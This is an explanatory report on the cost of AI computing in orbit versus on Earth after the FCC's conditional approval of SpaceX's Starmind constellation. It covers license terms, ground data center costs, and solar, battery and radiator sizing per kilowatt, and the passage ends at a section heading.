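# The Cost of AI Computing in Orbit and on Earth After the Approval of SpaceX's Starmind

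## What the FCC approved and what the price question is

An orbital data center is one or more satellites whose main job is to run computers, currently mostly the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Solar panels supply the electricity and the satellite radiates its heat into space, so it needs no grid connection, land or cooling water. But its builders must fit the computers into a spacecraft, pay for the rocket, and manage without on-site technicians to replace broken parts. The companies that want to build such satellites expect the trade-off to be worthwhile, but Dent (2026) notes in *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data* that outside experts have doubts.

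The largest of these plans belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses the radio frequencies satellites use, conditionally authorized SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites under the name Starmind. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) cites the nonprofit Secure World Foundation's list of nine companies with similar plans, five of them American. So far the FCC has approved only SpaceX's application.

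SpaceX has just over 11,000 satellites in orbit today, compared with the million the FCC approved, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). The company filed its application on 30 January. The FCC's public notice opening the application for comment (FCC, 2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the system as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use its star's entire power output.

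### The satellite and its computer

Scientific American noted at the time that the January application gave few details of the satellites' size, exact orbits or cost. SpaceX showed a first design, AI1, in June. It is 20 meters tall and 70 meters across with its solar wings open, wider than a Boeing 747-8, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026).

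The power figure is less certain. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes AI1 as a 150-kilowatt satellite. *Starmind AI1* (Schock, 2026) gives 150 kilowatts as the peak output of the solar wings and lists a radiator of 110 square meters. A radiator is a panel that emits heat as infrared light, the only way to shed heat continuously in a vacuum. By October the design had apparently grown. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) reports panels of more than 250 kilowatts, about a fifth more than those of the International Space Station, and a span of over 75 meters.

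The difference matters because the comparison with a ground data center depends on IT power, the electrical power that reaches the computers. Panels have to produce more than that, because some of their output runs the satellite's own equipment and some is lost on the way to the chips. If 150 kilowatts is the panels' peak output, the computers get less than 150. If it is the computers' load, panels of 250 kilowatts would be more than enough, and the June and October figures would be consistent. The second reading is a reasonable guess. Assuming a round 150 kilowatts each, a million satellites would come to 150 gigawatts, roughly the output of 150 large nuclear reactors.

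More is public about the computer. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, presented it as Kyber Galaxy on 1 December at its developer conference in Washington. It is a modified version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet of AI chips that Nvidia sells for data centers on the ground, and is about one-third of the size and weight, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026) reports that Nvidia and SpaceX designed it together for the Starmind satellites. Each unit holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculation, and 36 general-purpose CPUs, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX's 2027 Launch* (2026) gives 32 CPUs, but most accounts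 give 36. If each satellite carries one unit, the full constellation would need 72 million GPUs.

Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*, gives the most detail on what Nvidia changed. The hardware tolerates radiation and can recover from single-event upsets, the errors that occur when a cosmic ray strikes a circuit. Its materials give off little vapor in a vacuum, and it has no internal cables. The unit weighs about half a metric ton, which would be a little over 3 kilograms per kilowatt at 150 kilowatts. This low figure excludes the solar wings, the radiator and the body of the satellite.

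No part of Starmind has flown. The companies plan the first launch for 2027 on Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, and Schock reports that prototypes will launch that year at the earliest. Until then, every figure for Starmind describes a design, which changed noticeably between June and October.

### Where the satellites fly and how work reaches them

The authorization covers low orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, in six combinations of altitude and inclination (the orbit's angle to the equator). SpaceX had asked for a wider band, up to 2,000 kilometers.

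The most valuable low orbit for orbital data centers is the dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps a satellite in sunlight nearly all the time. The satellite crosses the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening, local time. The plane of an ordinary orbit keeps roughly the same direction in space while the Earth moves around the Sun, so after three months a satellite that began on the day-night line would pass through the Earth's shadow on every lap. Engineers prevent this by choosing an inclination slightly past the poles. The extra pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge then turns the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day, just enough to keep pace with the Sun. The orbit is economically attractive because a solar panel that is almost never in the dark produces more electricity over a year, and the satellite needs only a small battery.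 But everybody with an orbital data center wants the same orbits, and Smith describes the risk of collisions there as real.

Data would travel to and from the Starmind satellites mostly by laser. According to Introl, a company that installs data center equipment, the plan is for Starmind satellites to connect to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet constellation, whose satellites pass the data to one another by laser until it reaches one that can send it to a ground station. User requests would take the same route in reverse. Introl puts the capacity of today's Starlink lasers at 200 gigabits per second per link, with three lasers on each satellite, and that of the next generation at 1 terabit per second.

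SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites would transmit by radio only when their laser links had a problem, so normally none would be transmitting by radio. An orbital data center of this kind therefore cannot sell its output without a second constellation to relay it. SpaceX owns such a constellation, but its competitors would have to build or rent one.

### What the license grants

CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the FCC's order restricts Starmind's use of radio. SpaceX may use two ranges in the Ka band, a set of high frequencies common in satellite communication, only for backup and emergency control of the satellites, not for routine traffic. The ranges are 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz from satellite to ground and 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz from ground to satellite. SpaceX must coordinate with the other operators in those frequencies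 and cannot claim protection from their interference. If a Starmind transmission causes documented harmful interference, SpaceX must stop it immediately until the problem is solved.

That last condition could hurt SpaceX, because an operator with a documented complaint can in principle shut off the only channel to a satellite whose lasers have failed. SpaceX had argued that a satellite would use radio only when it was already in trouble, so limits beyond the normal rules could mean losing satellites.

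Press reports give different dates for the start and end of deployment, mostly because the order contains four deadlines. CircleID lists each deadline as a number of satellites. The last column below, calculated by simple division, shows the average pace SpaceX would need to just meet each deadline, excluding replacements for satellites that fail.

| Deadline | Satellites in total | Average pace since the previous deadline |
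|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | about 140 a day |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | about 365 a day |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | about 680 a day |

The 2033 deadline is therefore very easy to meet, but meeting the 2040 deadline would be extraordinary. SpaceX launched its first large batch of Starlink satellites in May 2019 and now has 11,000 in orbit, an average of about four added per day.

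Newsweek adds that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites, which seems inconsistent with a deadline for the full number. Most likely, the deadlines are conditions for keeping the license, which allows "up to" a million, and do not oblige the company to launch anything. Smith explains that the FCC sets deadlines to prevent companies from holding unused frequencies that others could use. SpaceX must also report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has taken out of service.

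The license runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in 2027, the license ends in 2042, and a satellite launched to meet the final deadline could operate under it for only about two years unless the FCC renews it.

Operators usually dispose of satellites in low orbits by letting them burn up in the atmosphere. SpaceX asked for an exemption that would let it dispose of some of its satellites differently, and the FCC has put off the decision. The alternatives are to move a satellite to a higher orbit around the Earth or into an orbit around the Sun. Both take fuel, and so does steering a satellite down from the highest permitted orbits, where the air is too thin to slow it much. The FCC's decision will affect the mass of the satellites and therefore their cost.

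### The objections

The satellite internet companies Amazon Leo and Viasat objected to the application, as did the American Astronomical Society. Concerns in the proceeding included interference with other operators' signals, crowded orbits, debris, and the environmental effects of launching on this scale. The Secure World Foundation asked for a technical review that went well beyond radio to cover the effects of more frequent launches and of large numbers of satellites burning up in the atmosphere.

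SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March, opens with the "surging demand" for AI computing, which the company says it needs the satellites to meet. SpaceX had made a related argument when it asked to skip the FCC's processing round, in which the agency considers competing applications for the same frequencies together. It said its record of launching new satellite services quickly made the benefits of the system "foreseeable rather than speculative". That record is real and is evidence that SpaceX can put satellites up fast, but it doesn't show whether computing on them would be cheap.

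The FCC did not rule on the merits of the environmental and astronomy concerns because it considers both to be outside its jurisdiction. The astronomers' society called itself "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that the FCC should weigh the damage to optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency can. Such damage does not appear in any company's accounts, so an estimate of what orbital computing costs SpaceX leaves it out, just as an estimate of what a ground data center costs its owner leaves out the effect on the neighbors' water supply.

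The approval lets SpaceX operate satellites under certain conditions, but it includes no finding about cost. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr's remark about America "leading the world into the era of super intelligence" was his own comment on the decision. The first deadline requires only one working satellite, so even a company that doubted its own plan could keep the authorization until late 2035.

### The claim about cost

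SpaceX itself has made a much stronger claim. In its January filing, it wrote that within a few years "the lowest cost to generate AI compute will be in space", as Scientific American reported. ("Compute" means computing capacity.) The claim is bold because the same filing hardly described the satellites' size or cost. Tech Times, after seeing the AI1 design in June, still called the economics unproven. Nvidia's decision to build a computer for orbit is some evidence that the project is serious, but Nvidia makes money from selling chips whether or not its customers save anything by launching them.

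The sentence in the filing is also ambiguous about whose cost it refers to. SpaceX charges customers a price per kilogram to reach orbit that is higher than its own launch cost. It bears only that cost when it launches its own satellites, while a competitor using the same rocket pays the full price. Space could therefore become the cheapest place for AI for SpaceX but remain expensive for everyone else.

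Price and cost can also differ when computing capacity is sold to customers. Tech Times mentioned in June that Anthropic and Google were already renting capacity, which at that date can only have meant machines on the ground. The price such customers pay can be well above cost when capacity is scarce, and a company that wants to win a market can set it below cost for a while. A low price for orbital computing would therefore not by itself show that it is cheap to produce.

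### How to compare the two

A fair comparison uses the cost of the same amount of useful computing in orbit and on Earth. A convenient unit is one kilowatt of IT power for one year. This works as a measure of computing when both sides use identical chips, which do the same work with the same electricity. Kyber Galaxy uses the same Vera Rubin design as the cabinets on the ground, so the two can be compared this way. The measure fails when one side has newer chips, because they do more work per kilowatt, so a satellite that still carries its original chips after five years has to count for less.

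The year is in the unit because the two kinds of data center spend their money at different times. A satellite costs nearly everything before it does any work, and then its sunlight is free. A ground data center also costs a great deal at the start but goes on to receive an electricity bill every month. To add a purchase to a yearly bill one has to convert it into an annualized cost, which is the purchase price spread over the years of use, with interest. The formula is the one for a loan with equal yearly payments:

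annualized cost = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the purchase price, r the interest rate and n the number of years. Suppose that a piece of equipment costs $10,000, lasts five years, and that the money for it costs 8 percent a year. Dividing by five gives $2,000 a year, but the formula gives about $2,505, because the owner has to pay for the money as well as for the equipment. If the same equipment lasts ten years, the figure falls to about $1,490. If lenders consider the project risky and want 12 percent, the five-year figure rises to about $2,774. How long a satellite lasts and how nervous its investors are can thus move the result by a large amount, even when nobody disagrees about what it costs to build.

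The last step corrects for idle time. Effective utilization is the share of installed computing power that does useful work after outages, faults and waiting. The yearly total, divided by this share, is the cost of a kilowatt that is really working:

cost per useful kilowatt-year = (annualized purchases + yearly bills) ÷ (IT power × effective utilization)

Suppose the $10,000 bought one kilowatt of equipment with a five-year life, financed at 8 percent. Each useful kilowatt-year would cost about $2,640 at 95 percent utilization and about $3,130 at 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. A machine that nobody can repair must cost considerably less per installed kilowatt to match the cost per useful kilowatt-year of one that a technician can fix quickly.

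Parity is the point at which computing costs the same in orbit as on Earth. SpaceX claims that computing will cost less in orbit within a few years of January 2026. That is well before the license requires more than one working satellite.

Much of the detailed technical work on the question comes from Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who wrote a series of four papers on orbital data centers in 2026. The first dates from April, two months before SpaceX showed the AI1 design, and the second from August. The press began covering the series only in late November, around the time of the FCC's decision.

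## What AI computing costs on Earth and how much free sunlight could save

The case for computing in orbit begins with electricity, which a satellite doesn't have to buy. Electricity is the main operating cost of a data center on the ground, as Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues note in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). But operating costs are a small part of the total cost of AI computing. Most of the money goes on chips, which a satellite also needs.

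### What the buyer pays for

*To Boldly Go*, a cost analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), prices a small cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs with 30.5 kilowatts of IT power. The two servers cost $880,400. Networking, storage, software and similar items add $89,956 and a service contract adds $15,802, so the computing equipment comes to $986,158, or about $32,300 per kilowatt. The building, with its electrical and cooling plant, costs another $382,000, or about $12,500 per kilowatt. Computing equipment makes up about 72 percent of the total purchase price.

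According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the brokerage Bernstein has a similar breakdown, with close to a third of the purchase price going to mechanical and electrical systems. Generators and turbines make up about 6 percent of the total, transformers about 5 percent, and uninterruptible power supplies, which bridge a power failure, about 4 percent. Cooling makes up only about 4 percent.

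### Figures with chips and figures without

Published costs per kilowatt are three or four times higher when they include the chips, and readers often have to work out whether a given figure does.

The consultancy CRA (2025) estimates that a hyperscale data center, the kind the largest cloud companies build, costs about $12 million per megawatt, which is too little to include AI chips. New Space Economy cites the property firm JLL's 2026 forecast of $11.3 million per megawatt, which covers the building and its basic plant but not land or IT equipment. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, uses a range of $10 million to $40 million per megawatt and deliberately leaves out chips and servers. Data centers in orbit and on Earth both need them, so he calls their cost "largely common-mode".

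Other estimates cover the full cost of a data center. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt US data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year, including chips, electricity, staff, land and taxes. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives $37.6 billion per gigawatt over five years for a data center on the grid. The consulting firm BCG gives $230 million to $300 million per megawatt over 20 years.

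| Source | Cost per kilowatt of IT power | Includes chips? |
|---|---|---|
| CRA | $12,000 to build | No |
| JLL, cited by New Space Economy | $11,300 to build | No |
| Turyshev | $10,000–40,000 to build | No |
| Nishball and colleagues | $44,900 to build and equip | Yes |
| Epoch AI | $8,500 a year | Yes |
| Forethought | about $7,500 a year | Yes |
| BCG | $11,500–15,000 a year | Yes |

The yearly figures for Forethought and BCG come from simple division. Forethought's figure is the lowest partly because it appears to include the chips at their purchase price, without interest.

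JLL's figure of up to $25 million per megawatt for fitting out a building for AI may well include the chips already. New Space Economy, which reports the figure, treats the chips as a further expense, but Forethought counts $25.6 million of IT hardware per megawatt, nearly the same amount. If JLL's figure does include the chips, adding them separately would count them twice.

Leaving out the chips also makes orbit look relatively more expensive. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) puts infrastructure without chips at $17 per watt on the ground and $75 in orbit, about 4.5 times as much. Adding $32 of computing equipment per watt to both reduces the ratio to about 2.2, but the gap is still $58 per watt.

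A data center's cost per kilowatt depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI distinguishes the power used by GPUs, by whole servers, by all IT equipment, and by the entire facility, including cooling and electrical losses. The same building looks cheaper per kilowatt of facility power than per kilowatt of IT power because its cost is divided by more kilowatts.

### One kilowatt for one year

Nishball and colleagues assume that money costs 10.3 percent a year, that computing equipment lasts five years and that the building lasts 15. With the formula for annualized cost, each dollar spent on the equipment then costs about 26.6 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the building about 13.4 cents. For one kilowatt of IT power:

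computing equipment: $32,333 × 0.2658 ≈ $8,595 a year

building and plant: $12,525 × 0.1337 ≈ $1,675 a year

Electricity needs two corrections. A data center buys more power than its computers use, because cooling and electrical losses take some of it. Engineers call the ratio of facility power to IT power the power usage effectiveness, and Nishball and colleagues set it at 1.35. Computers also rarely draw their full rated power. Nishball and colleagues assume 80 percent on average, at the top of the 70 to 80 percent that Newkirk and colleagues give for servers training large models. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the yearly bill is:

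electricity: 8,760 hours × $0.087 × 1.35 × 0.80 ≈ $823 a year

Operating costs in the SemiAnalysis example come to $0.21 per GPU-hour, or about $965 a year per kilowatt. That leaves roughly $140 for technicians and everything else.

The total is about $11,230. Computing equipment accounts for 77 percent of it, the building for 15, electricity for 7, and staff and other running costs for about 1. (The published total of $2.37 per GPU-hour works out slightly lower, at about $10,900, because it assumes monthly payments.)

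Electricity's share is nearly the same in Epoch AI's estimate, which assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a much more efficient facility with a power usage effectiveness of 1.14, and an average load of 71 percent. Electricity then costs about $590 a year per kilowatt, or 7 percent of the $8,500 total. This share depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful. The yearly total is about $13,000 per kilowatt if IT equipment lasts three years and about $7,000 if it lasts seven, so electricity's share would be 4.5 or 8.4 percent, respectively.

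### What free power could save

If electricity in orbit were free and nothing else changed, a kilowatt of computing in the SemiAnalysis example would cost about $10,410 a year instead of $11,230. Free power could therefore save at most about 7 percent, and the real saving would be smaller because the solar panels cost money.

Nothing suggests that the chips would be cheaper in orbit. Forethought and the consulting firm Bain both use the same chip price for orbit and Earth. Nishball and colleagues calculate that the computing equipment for their orbital cluster would be about half a percent cheaper to buy, because going without a service contract saves more than the $10,526 of extra testing needed before launch.

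Extra interest would more than cancel out the savings from free sunlight. Nishball and colleagues expect investors in early orbital data centers to demand 15 percent a year, instead of 10.3 percent on the ground, which raises the cost of the computing equipment from $1.81 to $2.00 per GPU-hour. The extra interest on that equipment alone comes to about $870 per kilowatt each year, slightly more than the whole electricity bill on the ground. The 15 percent is an assumption, and they expect the rate to fall to the ground level within about ten years. When it is halfway there, the extra interest would still use up about half of the savings.

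BCG's figures are even less favorable to orbit. BCG estimates that an orbital data center costs $660 million to $750 million per megawatt over 20 years. GPUs account for about half of this, or $330 million to $375 million, which is more than BCG's total for a data center on Earth, including chips and building. The likely explanation is that working chips are lost when satellites fail, since BCG's improvement scenarios start from a failure rate of 30 percent.

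### Cheap power in Texas, expensive power in California

The 8.7 cents in the worked example is close to what US industry pays. YCharts' *US Average Retail Price of Electricity in the Industrial Sector* (2026) gives 8.53 cents for December 2025, using data from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA calculates such prices by dividing utilities' revenue by the electricity they sell, according to its *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). The result is an average, so a large data center with its own contract may pay more or less.

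Electricity is cheaper in Texas, where the industrial price was 6.67 cents per kilowatt-hour in December, according to YCharts' *Texas Electric Utility Industrial Retail Price* (2026). A table of EIA prices that the blog The Million Dollar Way (2026) copied in April lists 7.25 cents. At the lower price, electricity for a kilowatt of IT power costs about $630 a year, which is 5.7 percent of the total cost. The share rises to 6.2 percent at the higher price.

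For California, The Million Dollar Way lists a commercial electricity price of 26.92 cents per kilowatt-hour. That average includes shops and offices, and very large customers usually pay less, so it probably overstates what a data center would pay. Even at that price, electricity would cost about $2,550 a year, or about 20 percent of the total.

Free power is therefore worth about four times as much in California as in Texas. But a company willing to put its computers in orbit should also be willing to put them in Texas, so orbit has to cost less than the cheapest place on Earth with room for another data center. The California figure matters only if the cheaper places run out of power.

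### If building on Earth gets harder

Newkirk and colleagues report waiting times of four to seven years for gas turbines, multi-year backlogs for transformers, and queues of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions. Industrial electricity prices rose 8.6 percent in the year to February 2026, according to Developments Today's *Power bills kept climbing early in 2026*. Jaffe (2026), writing for the training company EUCI, reports that the average price for all customers rose much faster in two states with many new data centers, by 26.3 percent in Virginia and 21.9 percent in Ohio. Because electricity is a small share of the cost, even an increase like Virginia's would raise the total in the worked example by only about 2 percent.

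Companies that cannot wait for a grid connection generate their own electricity, which Nishball and colleagues estimate costs 11 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. They also note that grid power can already cost around 15 cents in major US markets, well above the price in their example. At 17 cents, electricity's share rises to about 13 percent.

Running entirely on solar panels and batteries costs much more. Newkirk and colleagues find that distributing the power as direct current saves 18 percent, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the usual alternating current. This implies that even the cheaper design averages about 41 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity would be 27 percent of the total. However, the average covers the whole continental United States, and a developer would choose somewhere sunny.

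Forethought quotes a similar price, about 46 cents, for an off-grid facility that uses only renewable energy, but it spreads the cost of the equipment over just five years of output, although solar panels last about 25 years. With the cost spread over a longer period and gas backing up on-site solar panels, Forethought's five-year total is $36.8 billion per gigawatt, slightly less than for a data center on the grid. Leaving the grid therefore doesn't have to be expensive if gas turbines are available.

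Computing in orbit also avoids some costs other than electricity. A satellite needs no land, although Epoch AI counts only the interest on the money tied up in land, because land does not wear out. It also needs no generators, transformers or uninterruptible power supplies. Bernstein's shares for these three add up to 15 percent of the purchase price, which would be about $900 a year per kilowatt in the SemiAnalysis example. Free electricity and not needing this equipment would together save about 15 percent of the total. If computing in orbit also needed no building or staff, and had no costs of its own, the saving would reach about 23 percent.

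The building is also becoming more expensive. The average cost in JLL's data was $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020, about a third less than JLL forecasts for 2026. Nishball and colleagues expect grid-connected sites to cost $12 million to $15 million per megawatt, and sites with their own power generation to cost $15 million to $20 million. They expect further capacity to cost more than $20 million per megawatt once manufacturers have to build new factories for transformers and other equipment.

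The table below changes one or two inputs of the worked example at a time. Its last column shows the saving if orbit provided everything except the computing equipment for free.

| Case | Cost per kilowatt-year | Electricity's share | Share of everything except computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $11,230 | 7% | 23% |
| Texas, 6.67 cents | $11,040 | 6% | 22% |
| California, 26.92 cents | $12,960 | 20% | 34% |
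| Scarce capacity: $20,000 building, 17 cents | $13,020 | 12% | 34% |
| Solar and batteries only, 41 cents | $14,290 | 27% | 40% |
| Computing equipment at half price | $6,940 | 12% | 38% |

The scarce-capacity case somewhat favors orbit, because it may count the cost of the generators twice, once in the price of the building and again in the price of the electricity. None of the cases includes the cost of waiting for power, which the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* considers more important than the price of energy.

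Chip prices matter as much as anything that happens to the grid. A company that made its own chips cheaply could save a larger percentage by moving to orbit, because power and buildings would be a larger part of its costs. More expensive chips would make the percentage smaller. Futurum Group argues that ground data centers are becoming easier for orbit to beat on cost, because Nvidia's guidance for its next large systems points toward $100 per watt, compared with Futurum's figure of $75 for orbital infrastructure. But the $75 excludes chips, and the $100 almost certainly includes them. If a ground data center did cost $100 per watt, with $83 of that spent on computing equipment, electricity's share of the cost would fall to about 3 percent.

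These figures also imply a budget for the satellite. In the worked example, everything except the computing equipment costs about $2,640 a year per kilowatt. To match that, a satellite that lasts five years and is financed at the same 10.3 percent could cost no more than about $9,900 per kilowatt to build, launch and operate ($2,640 ÷ 0.2658). In the scarce-capacity case, the limit is about $16,600.

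Turyshev's range of $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt allows more, mainly because his simplest test compares the full price of a ground facility with the price of a satellite, even though the facility may last three times as long. The test also leaves out the ground facility's electricity bill. That omission lowers the range, but five years of electricity have a present value of only about $3,100 per kilowatt.

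## How much satellite each kilowatt needs: solar panels, batteries and radiators

To match the cost of a ground data center, an operator can spend about $9,900 per kilowatt to build, launch and operate a satellite that lasts five years. Whether that is enough depends mostly on the satellite's mass per kilowatt of IT power, because heavier satellites cost more to launch and usually more to build.

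Turyshev worked out this figure in *Orbital Data Centers* for a satellite that delivers one megawatt to its computers. At that size, the satellite's mass in tons equals its kilograms per kilowatt (all tons here are metric). One megawatt is a round number that makes the physics easy to follow, but he expects real systems to consist of many smaller satellites, often using 100 kilowatts each as an example.

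### Solar panels

To the power for the computers, Turyshev adds 25 percent for coolant pumps, thrusters, steering equipment, lasers and electrical losses:

total power = 1.25 × IT power = 1.25 megawatts

*Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026), which sizes satellites of roughly Starmind's power, uses the same allowance.

New solar panels have to produce more than 1.25 megawatts. Converters and wiring lose some of the electricity, the panels must recharge the batteries after each pass through the Earth's shadow, and radiation and wear reduce their output over the years. Turyshev combines these effects in one formula:

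power of new panels = total power ÷ e × [1 + (1 − f) ÷ (f × b)] ÷ a

Here e is the efficiency of the wiring and converters (92 percent), f the share of time in sunlight (95 percent), b the share of stored energy that the batteries give back (90 percent), and a the share of their original output that the panels still produce at the end of their life (85 percent). The result is:

1.25 ÷ 0.92 × 1.058 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.69 megawatts

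Sunlight near Earth carries 1,361 watts per square meter. Turyshev assumes the panels convert 300 of those watts into electricity, so the array measures about 5,640 square meters when new. *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) compares that to an American football field. At 100 watts per kilogram, the array weighs 16.9 tons.

Each kilowatt of computing therefore needs about 1.7 kilowatts of new panels. This ratio helps explain the conflicting power figures for Starmind. *Высота как у 7-этажного дома, 70 метров солнечных панелей* (Dexter, 2026) describes the AI1 design as having up to 150 kilowatts of computing power. By Turyshev's formula, that would take about 254 kilowatts of panels, which fits Jin's October figure. The match could be a coincidence, but it supports reading the 150 kilowatts as the power the computers use.

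Cheaper solar cells need a larger array. Forethought assumes ordinary silicon cells like those on Starlink satellites, which cost far less than traditional space-grade cells but lose about 8 percent of their output each year. After five years they retain 66 percent, compared with Turyshev's 85 percent. Forethought calculates that an array like that of the third-generation Starlink satellite weighs 17.6 kilograms per kilowatt of continuous electricity, and that a stripped-down version could weigh 8.4. With 25 percent overhead, the two arrays weigh 22 and 10.5 kilograms per kilowatt of IT power, compared with Turyshev's 16.9.

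### Batteries and the Earth's shadow

The batteries must carry the whole load through the longest eclipse:

battery mass = total power × length of eclipse ÷ usable energy per kilogram

A battery's usable energy is well below its rated capacity, because deep discharges wear it out and it loses capacity with age. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, August 2026) puts usable energy at 75 to 150 watt-hours per kilogram at the end of the battery's life. A 35-minute eclipse takes 0.73 megawatt-hours, so the batteries weigh 4.9 to 9.7 tons.

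Turyshev's total in *Orbital Data Centers*, however, includes no battery mass, because he assumes an orbit with no eclipses. A low dawn-dusk orbit still has some. The Earth's axis is tilted and the orbit passes slightly to one side of the poles, so for part of the year the Sun doesn't shine squarely onto the plane of the orbit and the satellite passes through the edge of the Earth's shadow. *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (2026) calculates how often this would happen in the orbits SpaceX applied for. The last column below applies Turyshev's battery figures to those eclipses.

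| Orbit | Hours in shadow per year | Longest eclipse | Batteries for one megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn-dusk, 500 km | 474 | 22.7 minutes | 3.2–6.3 tons |
| Dawn-dusk, 1,000 km | 130 | 13.0 minutes | 1.8–3.6 tons |
| Dawn-dusk, 1,400 km and above | 0 | none | none |
| Tilted 30 degrees to the equator, 500 km | 3,160 | 35.8 minutes | 5.0–9.9 tons |

Orbits without eclipses begin at about 1,400 kilometers, but the FCC has authorized Starmind only up to 1,002 kilometers. Unless SpaceX gets permission to go higher, its satellites will need batteries or have to stop computing in Earth's shadow.

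Pausing the computers during eclipses may be the better choice for work that can wait. They would be idle for 5.4 percent of the year at 500 kilometers and 1.5 percent at 1,000. Computing through every eclipse requires a larger solar array as well as batteries, because the eclipses are concentrated in a season of about two to three months. In the worst weeks, a satellite at 500 kilometers spends nearly a quarter of each orbit in shadow, and an array sized for 95 percent sunlight can't run the computers and recharge the batteries in the time that remains. By Turyshev's formula, the array would need to be about 28 percent larger, which would add another 4.7 tons.

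The orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator require considerably more hardware for the same electricity. At 500 kilometers, a satellite there is in sunlight only 64 percent of the time, so its array would weigh about 26 tons instead of 17. It would also drain its batteries on every orbit, or roughly 30,000 times in five years by Forethought's estimate. These orbits may still be useful for serving customers at particular times of day.

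### The radiator

Almost all the electricity a satellite uses ends up as heat, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount that a radiator can emit:

emitted power per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. Emissivity measures how well a surface emits compared with a perfect emitter.

Turyshev sets the radiator at 350 kelvin, or 77°C, where a perfect emitter gives off 851 watts per square meter. He assumes an emissivity of 0.90 and reduces the result by another 15 percent because the satellite's own structure blocks part of the view of empty space. That leaves 651 watts. The radiator also absorbs sunlight, sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the Earth's own infrared light, which he puts at 150 watts per square meter. The net figure is 501 watts:

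radiator area = 1,250,000 ÷ 501 ≈ 2,500 square meters

At 5 kilograms per square meter, including pipes and protection against punctures, the radiator weighs 12.5 tons.

A radiator's emission rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, so a radiator running 10 percent hotter would emit about 46 percent more. The table below repeats Turyshev's calculation at other temperatures.

| Radiator temperature | Area for one megawatt | Mass per kilowatt |
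|---|---|---|
| 27°C | 6,200 m² | 31 kg |
| 45°C | 4,250 m² | 21 kg |
| 60°C | 3,250 m² | 16 kg |
| 77°C (Turyshev) | 2,500 m² | 12.5 kg |
| 127°C | 1,300 m² | 6.5 kg |

The chips limit how hot the radiator can run. Heat only flows from hot to cold, so the chip has to be hotter than the metal plate that cools it, the plate hotter than the coolant, and the coolant hotter than the radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's Rubin chip, the kind in Starmind's computer, runs at 85 to 90°C when its coolant is at 45°C, and can maintain full speed with coolant up to about 60°C. At that point the chip is close to Nvidia's limit of 105°C. Forethought's upper limit for the coolant is similar, at 40 to 60°C.

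Turyshev's 77°C radiator is therefore too hot for these chips unless Nvidia finds a way to cool them with much warmer liquid. Running the radiator at 60°C instead adds nearly 4 kilograms per kilowatt, and running it at 45°C adds nearly 9.

Running the radiator as hot as the chips allow may not save anything either. Hotter transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage to work reliably. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that warming the coolant from 45 to 60°C raises the energy for each token (a word or fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes) by 29 percent, from 0.213 to 0.274 joules. The radiator becomes 23 percent smaller for each kilowatt, but each token produces 29 percent more heat. For the same work, the satellite therefore needs a radiator of about the same size and 29 percent more solar panels. This result depends on energy figures extrapolated from the one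 temperature at which Nvidia has published data.

### The mass of the whole satellite

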